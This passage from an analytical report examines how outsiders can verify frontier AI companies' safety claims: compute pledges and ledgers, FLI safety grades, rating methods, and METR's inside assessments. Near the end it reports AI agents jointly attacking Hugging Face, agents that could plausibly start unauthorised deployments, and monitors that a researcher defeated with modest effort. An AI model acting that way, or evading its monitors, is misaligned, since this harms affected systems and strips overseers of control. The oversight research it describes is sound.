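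It is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. A team getting 5% of the 2023 stock would also have been far below 20%, yet on the second reading OpenAI would have been on schedule. On the third reading, almost any allocation before the fourth year would have been consistent with the promise. That reading fits the team's research plan, even if it sounds like an excuse. The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher first and then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team's budget may not have covered the whole effort.

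However, OpenAI had called the team its "chief basic research bet" on superintelligence alignment, and closed it after ten months. Other teams would have had to use a great deal of compute on that problem to make up the difference. An assessor could reasonably conclude that in May 2024 OpenAI was probably not on course to keep its promise, but that the promise's wording allowed it to deny a breach.

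In August 2024, Altman reaffirmed that OpenAI would dedicate at least 20% of its computing resources to safety measures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. If that summary is accurate, the pledge had changed in two ways. The 20% no longer applied to a total fixed in 2023, so at the end of 2025 it would be about 340,000 H100-equivalents instead of 20,600. The pledge also covered "safety measures", which could include protections for existing products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI had said in 2023 that those protections were separate from the new team's work, so counting them would make the pledge easier to meet with things the company was already doing.

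Others had restated the promise imprecisely before Altman did. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #14*, a newsletter on the original announcement, described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", which leaves out the fixed date. An assessor should record the 2023 and 2024 versions as separate promises. The four-year period in the 2023 version ends in July 2027. OpenAI could settle most of the argument by publishing how much compute it had secured in July 2023 and how many chip-hours it has since spent on superintelligence alignment.

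### What spending data show and omit

Outsiders know far more about how much compute companies buy than about how they use it. The most detailed breakdown concerns training. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final training runs. The rest paid for experiments at different scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

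Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that published their accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs took 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These percentages are approximate because the accounts give total research spending, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of each training run from the number of calculations, chip prices and how efficiently the company used its chips.

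Only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs, contrary to the common assumption that research compute means training the next model. The remainder, roughly $4.5 billion, could easily have covered a serious safety programme, but this doesn't show that one existed. Alignment research would be part of that remainder, alongside a lot of work on making models more capable. Some safety work would also be in the 9.6%, since Denain and Wu count the later stages of training, when developers teach models to refuse dangerous requests, as part of the final run.

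Newer figures cover more of the companies' spending but have the same gap.

| Company and period | All compute | Research and training | Serving customers | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About $5 billion | Most of the rest | Not separated |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | About half | Not separated |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Not separated |
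| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | At least $5.93 billion, including internal use | $2.38 billion | Not separated |

The first three rows come from Epoch AI, which relies partly on press reports. It calls its estimates for Anthropic in 2025 "somewhat speculative", because second-hand reports of a company's finances leave some doubt about the underlying accounting.

The last row is based on better evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* describes 335 pages of finances and risks. The research figure is still an outsider's estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* took the total and subtracted the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free access to Claude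 could have cost. The remainder is about 66% of the total and includes Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude as well as research.

Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The company does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers, and separating out safety would require breaking those categories down further. Someone with all of Anthropic's cloud bills could therefore see what it paid for the shared pool, but not which teams used it.

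The totals are also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. That spending was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, which had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Dividing this year's safety budget by last year's total would therefore greatly overstate the safety share.

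### Staff, job postings and publications

Without a figure for safety compute, assessors often use other measures, most commonly headcount. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The estimate shows how small the field is, but headcount is a poor guide to compute because researchers differ so much in how much compute they use.

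If safety staff make up a fraction *s* of researchers, and each uses *r* times as much compute as a colleague who works on capabilities, then:

safety share of research compute = *sr* ÷ (*sr* + 1 − *s*)

If 5% of a company's researchers work on safety and each uses half as much compute as a researcher outside safety, safety gets 2.6% of research compute. If each uses twice as much, it gets 9.5%. These numbers are illustrative, and no public information establishes which ratio is closer to the truth at any particular company. For safety to reach 20% with the same staff, each safety researcher would need 4.75 times as much compute as a researcher outside safety.

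OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed, or roughly 3% of the approximately 770 people the company had employed the previous November. OpenAI had promised the team's effort 20% of its 2023 compute. Staff counts can't show whether the company kept that promise or gave the team almost no compute.

The value of *r* is probably also less stable than it used to be, because researchers now direct AI agents that use compute on their behalf. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. A safety team that adopts agents later than other teams could lose much of its share of compute even if its headcount stays the same.

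Job postings are easier to collect, and Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of those at Anthropic and OpenAI. Postings show whom a company wants to hire next, not how it uses its current staff. A team that keeps losing people may advertise more than one whose staff stay, so OpenAI could have looked more committed to safety after its researchers resigned in 2024. The proportion of safety postings also falls when a company advertises more sales jobs, even if nothing changes in research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a March 2026 analysis that found a fast increase in "go-to-market" roles, such as sales.

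Publication share is the most misleading of the three, because companies have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret and reputational reasons to publish safety research. A company might have 20 safety projects and 180 capabilities projects. If it publishes half of the safety projects and 5% of the capabilities projects, safety will be 10% of its projects but 53% of its papers (10 of 19). If competition later makes it stop publishing capabilities research, safety's share of its papers will rise to 100% even though its research hasn't changed.

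Publication counts are also hard to compare because companies publish different kinds of work in different places. Much of Anthropic's safety research appears only on a separate alignment blog, so a count based on its main research page understates it. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work that has little to do with its leading language models, which makes its safety share look smaller than that of a company without such a programme.

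These proxies are more useful for following one company over time. If the number of alignment researchers halves within a year while the rest of the research staff grows, the alignment team's share of compute has probably fallen too, and the assessor has a good reason to ask about it. But the proxies can't support a statement such as "this company spends 5% of its compute on safety", even when all three are consistent with each other.

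### Checking a ledger of jobs

An assessor with inside access could replace the proxies with a log of every job run on the company's chips. Each entry would need the job's start and end times, the number and type of chips, the person or agent who launched it, and its purpose. The software that assigns jobs to chips probably records most of this already, except the purpose.

The company and the assessor should agree on the labels for compute jobs before the period begins, with worked examples for difficult cases such as training on human feedback. Separate labels for alignment research, safety tests, safeguards and work that serves both safety and capabilities are better than a single "safety" label, because readers who define safety differently can add up the parts themselves. Two people can then label a sample of jobs without seeing each other's answers. If they often disagree, the definitions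 are too loose, and the assessor should report a range instead of one number.

A company's compute ledger is useful only if it is complete, so the assessor has to compare it with records that are harder for the company to alter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, so their cloud providers have their own records of what they supplied. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab get their compute from their parent companies, so an assessor would have to rely more on electricity use or data-centre records.

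Some chip-hours will always be missing from the ledger because chips break down or sit idle. Suppose cloud bills show 100 million chip-hours and the ledger accounts for 90 million, of which 5 million are labeled as safety work. The safety share is 5% if none of the missing 10 million was safety work and 15% if all of it was. The assessor should publish both limits, or keep asking about the missing hours until the limits are close together.

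Estimates based on spending and power can also differ. Epoch AI tried both methods on OpenAI and got nearly the same answer for the end of 2025, with 1.64 million H100-equivalents from spending and 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024, the results were 506,000 and 384,000. The gap was larger for Anthropic. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but its power capacity at the end of the year was about three-quarters of OpenAI's, according to an OpenAI memo to investors. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. The memo's figure may also be unreliable because it came from a competitor. An assessor with Anthropic's monthly bills and a list of its chips could find out which explanation is right.

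The labels need checking too. The assessor picks jobs at random after the company has closed the ledger, then reads the code, looks at the results and talks to whoever ran each one. If the company has mislabelled 5% of its jobs, the chance of finding at least one among 59 random jobs is:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

A few people could check a sample of 59 jobs within weeks. But jobs vary widely in size, and a plain random sample is as likely to include an afternoon's experiment as a months-long training run. If the ledger lists 10,000 jobs, a sample of 59 has only a 0.6% chance of including one particular run. Picking random chip-hours and checking the jobs they belong to works better. If the run took 10% of all the chip-hours, 59 such picks would have a 99.8% chance of including it.

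Finding no errors among 59 random chip-hours shows only that the error rate is probably below 5%. If a company reports that 6% of its compute went to safety but wrongly labelled 5% of all its chip-hours as safety, the true share is 1%. The assessor can therefore take a separate sample from the compute labelled as safety, where the company has most reason to exaggerate. If 59 random chip-hours from that group are all real safety work, then probably at least 95% of the group is, and the true share is probably at least 5.7%. Lowering the possible error to 1% would take a sample of 299 chip-hours with no errors.

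All of this works only if the company lets the assessor choose the sample and publish the findings, and the assessor is independent enough to report a bad result.

### Signed records from hardware

A company that wanted to deceive an assessor could leave a cluster of chips out of the ledger or edit entries afterwards. Some researchers have therefore studied whether the chips themselves could produce the records. A chip can contain a secret key and use it to sign a statement about the software it is running. Anyone with the matching public key can then detect any change to the statement. Nvidia's H100 already supports such statements, mainly so that customers who rent a machine can check that it is set up as the owner claims.

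In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more ambitious system for checking large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory, which inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each run to prove how training produced those weights. Inspectors would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly collect a large number.

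Such records could make it much harder to hide or invent a large job, but they would not show its purpose. An experiment that removes a model's refusals could be a safety test or the start of a less restricted product, and the chips would do the same calculations either way. Occasional snapshots are also best at catching long runs, and could miss the short experiments that make up a lot of safety research.

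Signed records also have practical limits. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and each manufacturer would have to support compatible records. Someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key and sign false statements. Full snapshots of the weights would be valuable to thieves, so a workable system would probably store short mathematical fingerprints of them and leave the weights with the developer. For now, signed records look more promising for checking whether a ledger is complete than for replacing people who read the code.

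### Is the share worth knowing?

A company can be careful without using much compute. Restricting access to an internal model, planning for the theft of its weights and asking biologists what an attacker would need all require hardly any, and some alignment research needs only small models. A company could also increase the share of its compute that goes to safety by repeating the same tests a thousand times without learning anything new.

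Safety's share of compute can fall even as the amount spent on it grows. Anthropic's compute spending is rising about fourfold a year, so if its safety budget only doubled each year, safety's share would halve each year. Whether that is a problem depends on the kind of safety work. Monitoring has to grow with the number of agents a company runs, and testing with the number of models, but a better method of detecting deception might need no more compute in a company ten times the size.

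These are good reasons not to rank companies by compute share, but the subject still matters because compute sometimes limits safety research. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute had held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas, and the team's whole plan depended on eventually having a great deal of it. Giving compute to safety teams can also mean giving up income. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its customers want more compute than it can supply, so it could earn money from any chip it gives to a safety team. A company's decision to give up that income is better evidence of its priorities than a statement that safety comes first.

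An assessor might learn more by asking whether safety teams get the compute they request, and how long they wait compared with other teams. Kahn's report of refused flex requests is relevant evidence, but it doesn't include how other teams' requests were handled. If OpenAI was refusing everyone's requests in early 2024, the refusals show a shortage of chips, but if it was granting most of the others, they show a choice to put other work first. A company could help assessors distinguish the two by recording refused requests in the same ledger as completed jobs.

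## Combining the evidence into a rating

An assessor who has checked a company's promises, test results, incidents and use of compute has dozens of findings that vary widely in quality, while most readers want a single grade. A grade makes companies easy to compare, but it hides which findings rest on a record with a date and which on a guess. It also usually lets good conduct in one area make up for bad conduct in another.

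### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence behind its AI Safety Index and most of its method, so outsiders can examine how it reached the grades. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. The Institute chose them mainly from a public leaderboard of model quality as it stood on 11 April 2026, and aimed to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten.

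Staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators differ widely in kind. One is whether a company runs controlled trials of how much its model helps people cause harm, which no company did for the models in this edition. Another is whether a company has signed the EU's code of practice.

The evidence runs to 3 June 2026 and includes company documents, research papers, benchmark results and journalism. The Institute also emailed the companies 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and those five took the top five places. Answering may have raised their ratings, because the Institute gives credit for it and the answers fill gaps in the record, but more careful companies may also be more willing to answer.

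Seven outside experts, volunteers according to the Future of Life Institute, graded the companies from A to F against a fixed standard. Each expert graded only the domains they knew about. The Institute set no weights within a domain, so one expert could give the most weight to military contracts and another to benchmark scores. The Institute averaged the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

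The last two columns of the table are recalculations from the published letters.

| Company | Grade | Reported score | Recalculated from domain letters | Recalculated without Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.40 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.80 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
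| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The weakest domain was Existential Safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company scored above a D+ in it. The grades predate the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers and California's lawsuit, so someone who quotes OpenAI's C in December is citing a grade for its conduct up to the spring.

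The Institute has to take official statements on trust, and it lists several other limitations. Benchmarks and known incidents probably understate the harm that AI products cause. Practices that produce documents are easier to grade than a company's safety culture. Seven people cannot cover every field, and letting them choose their own weights makes their grades less consistent.

### Testing the scores

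The Future of Life Institute publishes domain results only as letters. On the American scale it uses, a B is 3.0, a B- is 2.7, a C+ is 2.3, and so on. Converting the letters back to numbers gives every company a lower score than the reported one, apparently because the Institute rounds down. Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+, although it is much closer to a B-. A C+ for a domain can therefore mean anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and all nine reported scores are consistent with this. However, the Institute gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text.

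Information Sharing is a natural domain to leave out, because it covers disclosure and public positions more than how a company tests or controls its models. Removing it lowers the scores of the top three companies by 0.12 to 0.15 but doesn't change their order, and neither does removing any other single domain. In every domain, Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, so no choice of weights could reverse the order based on the letter grades alone.

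Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+ for Risk Assessment, but the Institute says OpenAI leads that domain. Its lead must be under 0.4 points. Even if it were 0.4, Risk Assessment would need about 57% of the total weight for OpenAI to overtake Anthropic overall, assuming the other five domains shared the rest equally.

Smaller differences mean much less. Z.ai scores 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, but the recalculation reverses their order, so it makes sense to call them tied. A single reviewer can also change a company's overall grade. The Institute does not publish how many people graded each domain, but if there were four and one of them raised a company's grade in one domain by a full letter, its overall score would rise by 0.04. That would lift OpenAI to a C+ and just about lift Anthropic to a B-. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much the reviewers disagreed.

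Averaging also lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing offsets its D+ for Existential Safety, though openness about a model would be little help if the company lost control of it. A simple remedy is to print each company's lowest domain grade, which is D+ for both Anthropic and OpenAI, beside the average.

### Reporting missing evidence as a range

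Reviewers did not all treat missing evidence the same way. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. A single grade conceals that choice, but a range can show it. The bottom of the range assumes the worst about every missing indicator and the top assumes the best:

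lowest score = (observed indicators × their average) ÷ all indicators

highest score = (observed indicators × their average + missing indicators × 4) ÷ all indicators

A rater might have evidence about a company on only 27 of 37 indicators, with an average score of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 4. If the company deserves 0 on the other ten, its average across all 37 is 67.5 ÷ 37, or 1.8. If it deserves 4 on all ten, its average is 107.5 ÷ 37, or 2.9. A rater who reported only the 2.5 would be assuming that the company does equally well on the ten indicators without evidence.

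The width of the range depends only on how much is missing. With four of 37 indicators missing, it is 0.43, which is more than the 0.38 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. An assessor can narrow the range by stating an assumption about the missing scores. If the company could not plausibly deserve less than 1 or more than 3 on any missing indicator, the range shrinks to between 2.1 and 2.6. The assessor can also lower the top of the range where a company has stayed silent despite a duty to disclose.

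A secretive company gets a wide range of possible scores, and its defenders will quote the top of it. Ranking companies by the bottom of the range removes that advantage but again treats a lack of disclosure as failure. I think it is fairest to publish the whole range with the number of missing indicators, and to rank two companies only when their ranges do not overlap.

### Two ratings with different methods

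*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) and the White House study by Wang and colleagues used narrow yes-or-no questions instead of expert grades.

| | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index | White House study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety conduct | Disclosure | Promises made in 2023 |
| Companies | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Indicators | 37, weighted by each reviewer | 100, one point each | 30, one point each |
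| Evidence | Public sources, journalism and a survey | Companies' own reports and documents | Companies' own documents |
| When evidence is missing | The reviewer decides | No point | No point |
| Order of the same three developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |

Yes-or-no questions let researchers measure how often scorers agree. Two people scored every item in each study. They initially agreed on 89.4% of items in the Transparency Index and 75.6% in the White House study, where the promises were vaguer. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 White House indicators, Anthropic 24 and Google 23. Because the scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the items in that study, a lead of one indicator is too small to support a ranking.

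Missing evidence is still a problem with narrow questions, because "no evidence" often means that nobody found it. Six companies, including Anthropic, submitted no report to the Transparency Index, so the researchers searched for the information themselves and had an AI agent search separately. The agent found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but missed information they had found on 8. People still had to check its results, some of which were irrelevant.

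### Why ratings disagree

Investors have faced the same problem for years with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six ESG rating agencies and attributed 56% of the divergence in their ratings to measurement (how a rater scores each subject), 38% to scope (which subjects it includes) and only 6% to weight (how much each subject counts).

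An assessor can separate differences in what two raters cover, how they score it and how they weight it by turning one rating into the other step by step. In an invented example, rater A gives a company 3 for its safety framework, 3 for testing and 0 for whistleblowing, and weights all three equally. Rater B ignores whistleblowing, scores the framework 3 and testing 2, and gives testing three-quarters of the weight.

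| Step | Score | Change | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A's score | 2.00 | | |
| Leave out whistleblowing | 3.00 | +1.00 | Scope |
| Use rater B's score for testing | 2.50 | −0.50 | Measurement |
| Use rater B's weights | 2.25 | −0.25 | Weight |

The two totals differ by only 0.25, but the raters disagree about a good deal, and their disagreements mostly cancel out. (Taking the steps in a different order would change the size of each one, so the assessor should state the order.)

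Differences in scope probably matter more among AI ratings than among ESG ratings, because the three AI ratings in the earlier table were designed to measure different things. DeepSeek placed above Meta in the Transparency Index but four places below it in the AI Safety Index. One reason is that DeepSeek disclosed more than Meta about the compute behind its model, a subject the Future of Life Institute does not grade.

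Two studies that share two authors reached different results on the protection of model weights because they measured it differently. Wang and colleagues used three indicators and evidence up to the end of 2024, and gave most companies a zero. Wan and colleagues used one indicator and later evidence, some of which companies published because of the index, and found that 8 of 13 companies disclosed their protective measures. Published averages also need checking. The White House paper gives the average for weight security as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because five companies scored above zero and none met all three indicators, which limits the average to 21%.

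Weights seem to matter little here too, at least for the one score that is easy to recalculate. The White House study weights each indicator equally, so a promise with seven indicators counts for more than one with two. Weighting the eight promises equally instead would raise OpenAI's score from 83.3% to 85.0%.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall opinion of a company influences the scores they give it on particular subjects. The Institute's reviewers could be prone to this, since they know which company they are grading and give one broad grade per domain. Anthropic leads five of the six domains, which could reflect better conduct, a good reputation or both. Grading all the companies on one indicator before moving to the next would probably reduce the effect.

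Agreement between ratings can also mislead. The Institute's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence, so when both rank Anthropic first, the results are not independent.

Berg (2025), in a later article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they cannot be checked against a single measurable outcome. AI safety ratings have the same problem, and requiring everyone to use one method would not solve it. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because doing so would lock in an imperfect measure, give companies a target to manipulate and discourage better research.

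### When companies adapt and indicators change

The Future of Life Institute wants its index to put reputational pressure on companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". In the Transparency Index, companies' scores rose by almost 10 points on average after the researchers shared initial results with them and discussed corrections and new disclosures.

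A company that publishes more deserves a higher transparency rating, but its safety practices may not have improved. The Future of Life Institute partly guards against mistaking paperwork for safety by grading companies' whistleblowing records as well as their policies, and reviewers found that the two did not match at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Assessors can do the same in other areas by pairing every indicator about a document with one about what staff did.

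Changing an index's indicators makes it harder to game, but also makes its scores harder to compare over time. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) presented the latest fall in the Transparency Index's average score as a decline in openness, but only nine of the 100 indicators were unchanged, while 55 were new and 36 were adapted from old ones. The researchers had deliberately made several indicators stricter, and the group of companies had also changed. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Direct comparisons like this are better evidence of a decline than the average scores.

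The AI Safety Index is more stable, with 35 of its 37 indicators carried over from the winter edition. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C is still hard to interpret, because its conduct may have worsened or the Institute may have started counting something it had left out before. OpenAI's score is 0.02 short of a C+, so an extra 0.12 in any one domain would have kept the old grade. Both new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, are in the Current Harms domain, and the panel also gained a member.

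xAI's fall is larger. The Future of Life Institute gave it 1.23 in the summer of 2025, almost twice its latest score. But xAI also failed to answer the survey for the first time, so part of the drop may come from missing information. To separate such causes, a rater could grade some of last year's evidence again under this year's indicators.

### The raters' own positions and funding

One indicator reflects the Institute's strong views on AI risk. It gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. This measures a company's agreement with a policy more than its safety conduct.

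Readers can test how much this outlook matters by removing the domain it should influence most, Existential Safety. The recalculated scores rise to 2.80 for Anthropic, 2.26 for OpenAI and 2.14 for Google DeepMind. Anthropic still ranks first, so someone who distrusts the panel has more reason to question how low the grades are than which company came first.

Mistral told Axios that the Institute's approach penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. The objection is partly valid for the indicator on whether companies stop customers from training away a model's safeguards, because this is much harder to prevent once anyone can download the model. But releasing weights does not explain Mistral's F for governance, since a company that does so can still publish a whistleblowing policy. IBM also releases its weights, and it scored 95 out of 100 in the Transparency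 Index.

Money and jobs can influence raters too. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, gave the Institute $10 million in 2015, though xAI's F doesn't suggest favouritism. Kevin Klyman, who worked on both the Transparency Index and the White House study, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose the move and state that they had finalised the scores by then. They also had another author review his contributions. A rater should publish such details, along with its donors and any payments from the companies it grades.

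### A model entry

Readers can challenge a rating more easily if each finding behind it is listed separately. The example below rates Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview on four criteria, worth one point each: whether Anthropic tested the model before general internal use, whether a bad result could have delayed that use, whether outsiders also tested the model first, and whether the tests caught the serious problems that later emerged. Evidence is "strong" if it includes records or an independent witness, "medium" if it is a specific statement that someone could contradict, and "weak" if it is a general assurance or an inference from silence.

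| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview adequately before giving staff general access on 24 February 2026 |
| Finding | Partly supported. Anthropic ran a 24-hour review and blocked access until research leaders had considered the results, but the review missed the most worrying behaviour |
| Evidence grade | Medium. The account is specific and includes an admission of failure, but it comes from Anthropic |
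| Range | 2 to 3 points out of 4. The uncertain point is whether outsiders tested the model first, which they probably did not |
| What would raise the score | An outside evaluator's access log or test record from before 24 February |
| What would lower the score | Internal logs showing general use before the review ended, or messages showing that leaders would have lifted the block whatever the result |

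If the outside evaluators confirmed that they received the model only after 24 February, the range would narrow to exactly 2.

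## What verification from inside requires

Access allows outsiders to verify a developer's claim only if they could discover that the claim is false and tell the public. For example, an access log could show whether outsiders tested Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic's staff began using it, but someone outside the company would have to read the log, trust it and be free to publish what it shows. Developers gave outsiders much deeper access in 2026 than before, but mostly on terms the developers controlled.

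### Conditions for an inside assessment

An inside assessor needs complete and authentic records, private access to staff, and freedom to choose the questions. The assessor must also be independent of the company in funding and business ties, and have the right to publish unfavourable findings and say what the company withheld.

An assessor first needs the company's original logs, test outputs and dated messages, preferably in the systems that produced them, because documents written for an assessor are still self-reports. The Frontier Model Forum concedes in its report on third-party assessments that documentation shows how a company intended its systems to work, which may differ from how they work in operation. Comparing records that different teams keep for different purposes can reveal gaps, such as an incident that appears in the security team's alerts but not on the safety team's list.

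Freedom to choose the questions matters because much outside testing has little to do with whether a company keeps its promises. The Forum describes three uses for outside assessors: checking the developer's own assessments, testing the model with different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Only the first shows directly whether the developer did its own work properly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance or their compliance with their safety frameworks.

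Staff can tell an assessor which records to ask for, but only if the assessor can interview the right people. Suppose 200 people worked on a model and ten of them know that the company skipped a test. An assessor who interviews 20 people at random has about a 66% chance of interviewing at least one of the ten. If the company picks the 20, the chance could be zero. The interviews also need to be private, since an employee may not admit to a skipped test with a manager in the room.

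An assessor's independence depends on its other ties to the developer as well as on who pays for the assessment. A firm that sells other services to a developer could lose that business by criticising the developer, and even an unpaid evaluator may soften its criticism of a company whose cooperation it needs next year.

Finally, assessors need to be able to tell readers when a company has removed something from a report. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the assessor found nothing or the company cut a serious finding.

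### METR's assessments

METR has assessed more frontier models than most outside groups, and its agreements show how the terms have changed. It published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after about three weeks with the model. OpenAI asks outside teams to apply their own methods to a particular capability, as it explains in *Strengthening safety with external testing*. METR's method estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own.

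That evaluation could provide some evidence about GPT-5's abilities but little about OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI also controlled publication. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), completed shortly before the launch, OpenAI said that outsiders needed its approval to publish pre-release results and that it had the final say on what went into a system card.

Evaluators have more freedom when they don't need a company's help. According to METR's list of its work, it assessed DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 without the companies' involvement. Nobody could veto those results, but METR couldn't see what happened inside the companies.

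Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. Staff may have used the model for months by then, and the danger may depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for scheming, wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain if companies accept the argument. But the Mythos Preview incidents, most of which happened before release, support the argument.

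METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies instead of a single model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down.

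METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information could appear in the public version. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in these terms. Any company could have left without explanation before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Such withdrawals could mislead the public. If 20 of 100 assessments uncovered a serious problem and half of those 20 companies left quietly, the public would see 90 reports, and only 10 of them (11%) would describe a serious problem, although the true rate was 20%.

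Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR told readers about a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. It admits that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These choices don't make the report's conclusions wrong, but they make it a poor basis for ranking the four companies.

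METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says its assessment of monitoring relied partly on the companies' own statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. It also drew on the work of a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic and showed that a skilled person could defeat the company's monitors with modest effort. Because the researcher tested the systems directly, this finding depends much less on Anthropic's word.

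The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was narrower and more rushed. Mother Jones reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit were given two days at OpenAI, then invited back twice, for a total of six days. They found that many agents had worked together on the attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the AI analysis was often wrong or missing key details. The investigators' report is good evidence for what they checked themselves, but it does little to show that nothing else happened.

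METR and Redwood Research also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the ones that affect its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

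| Condition | GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Hugging Face investigation, summer 2026 | Monitoring pilot, July to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Mainly the model itself | Internal models, and information the companies supplied | Large volume of material, six days on site | Internal code and documents |
| Choice of questions | METR's methods, applied to one capability | METR's question, asked of four companies | One incident | One monitoring system |
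| Staff access | Limited role in a test of the model | Company staff helped work out the process | OpenAI assigned a technical contact | Some technical staff, with escorts on site |
| Independence | No payment; METR accepts free access to models | The same | The same for METR; one researcher from another nonprofit | Two nonprofits |
| Publication | Pre-release results needed OpenAI's approval | No company approval of the report; unannounced redactions possible | Public report on 26 August | Broad summary only; evaluators could not disclose redactions |

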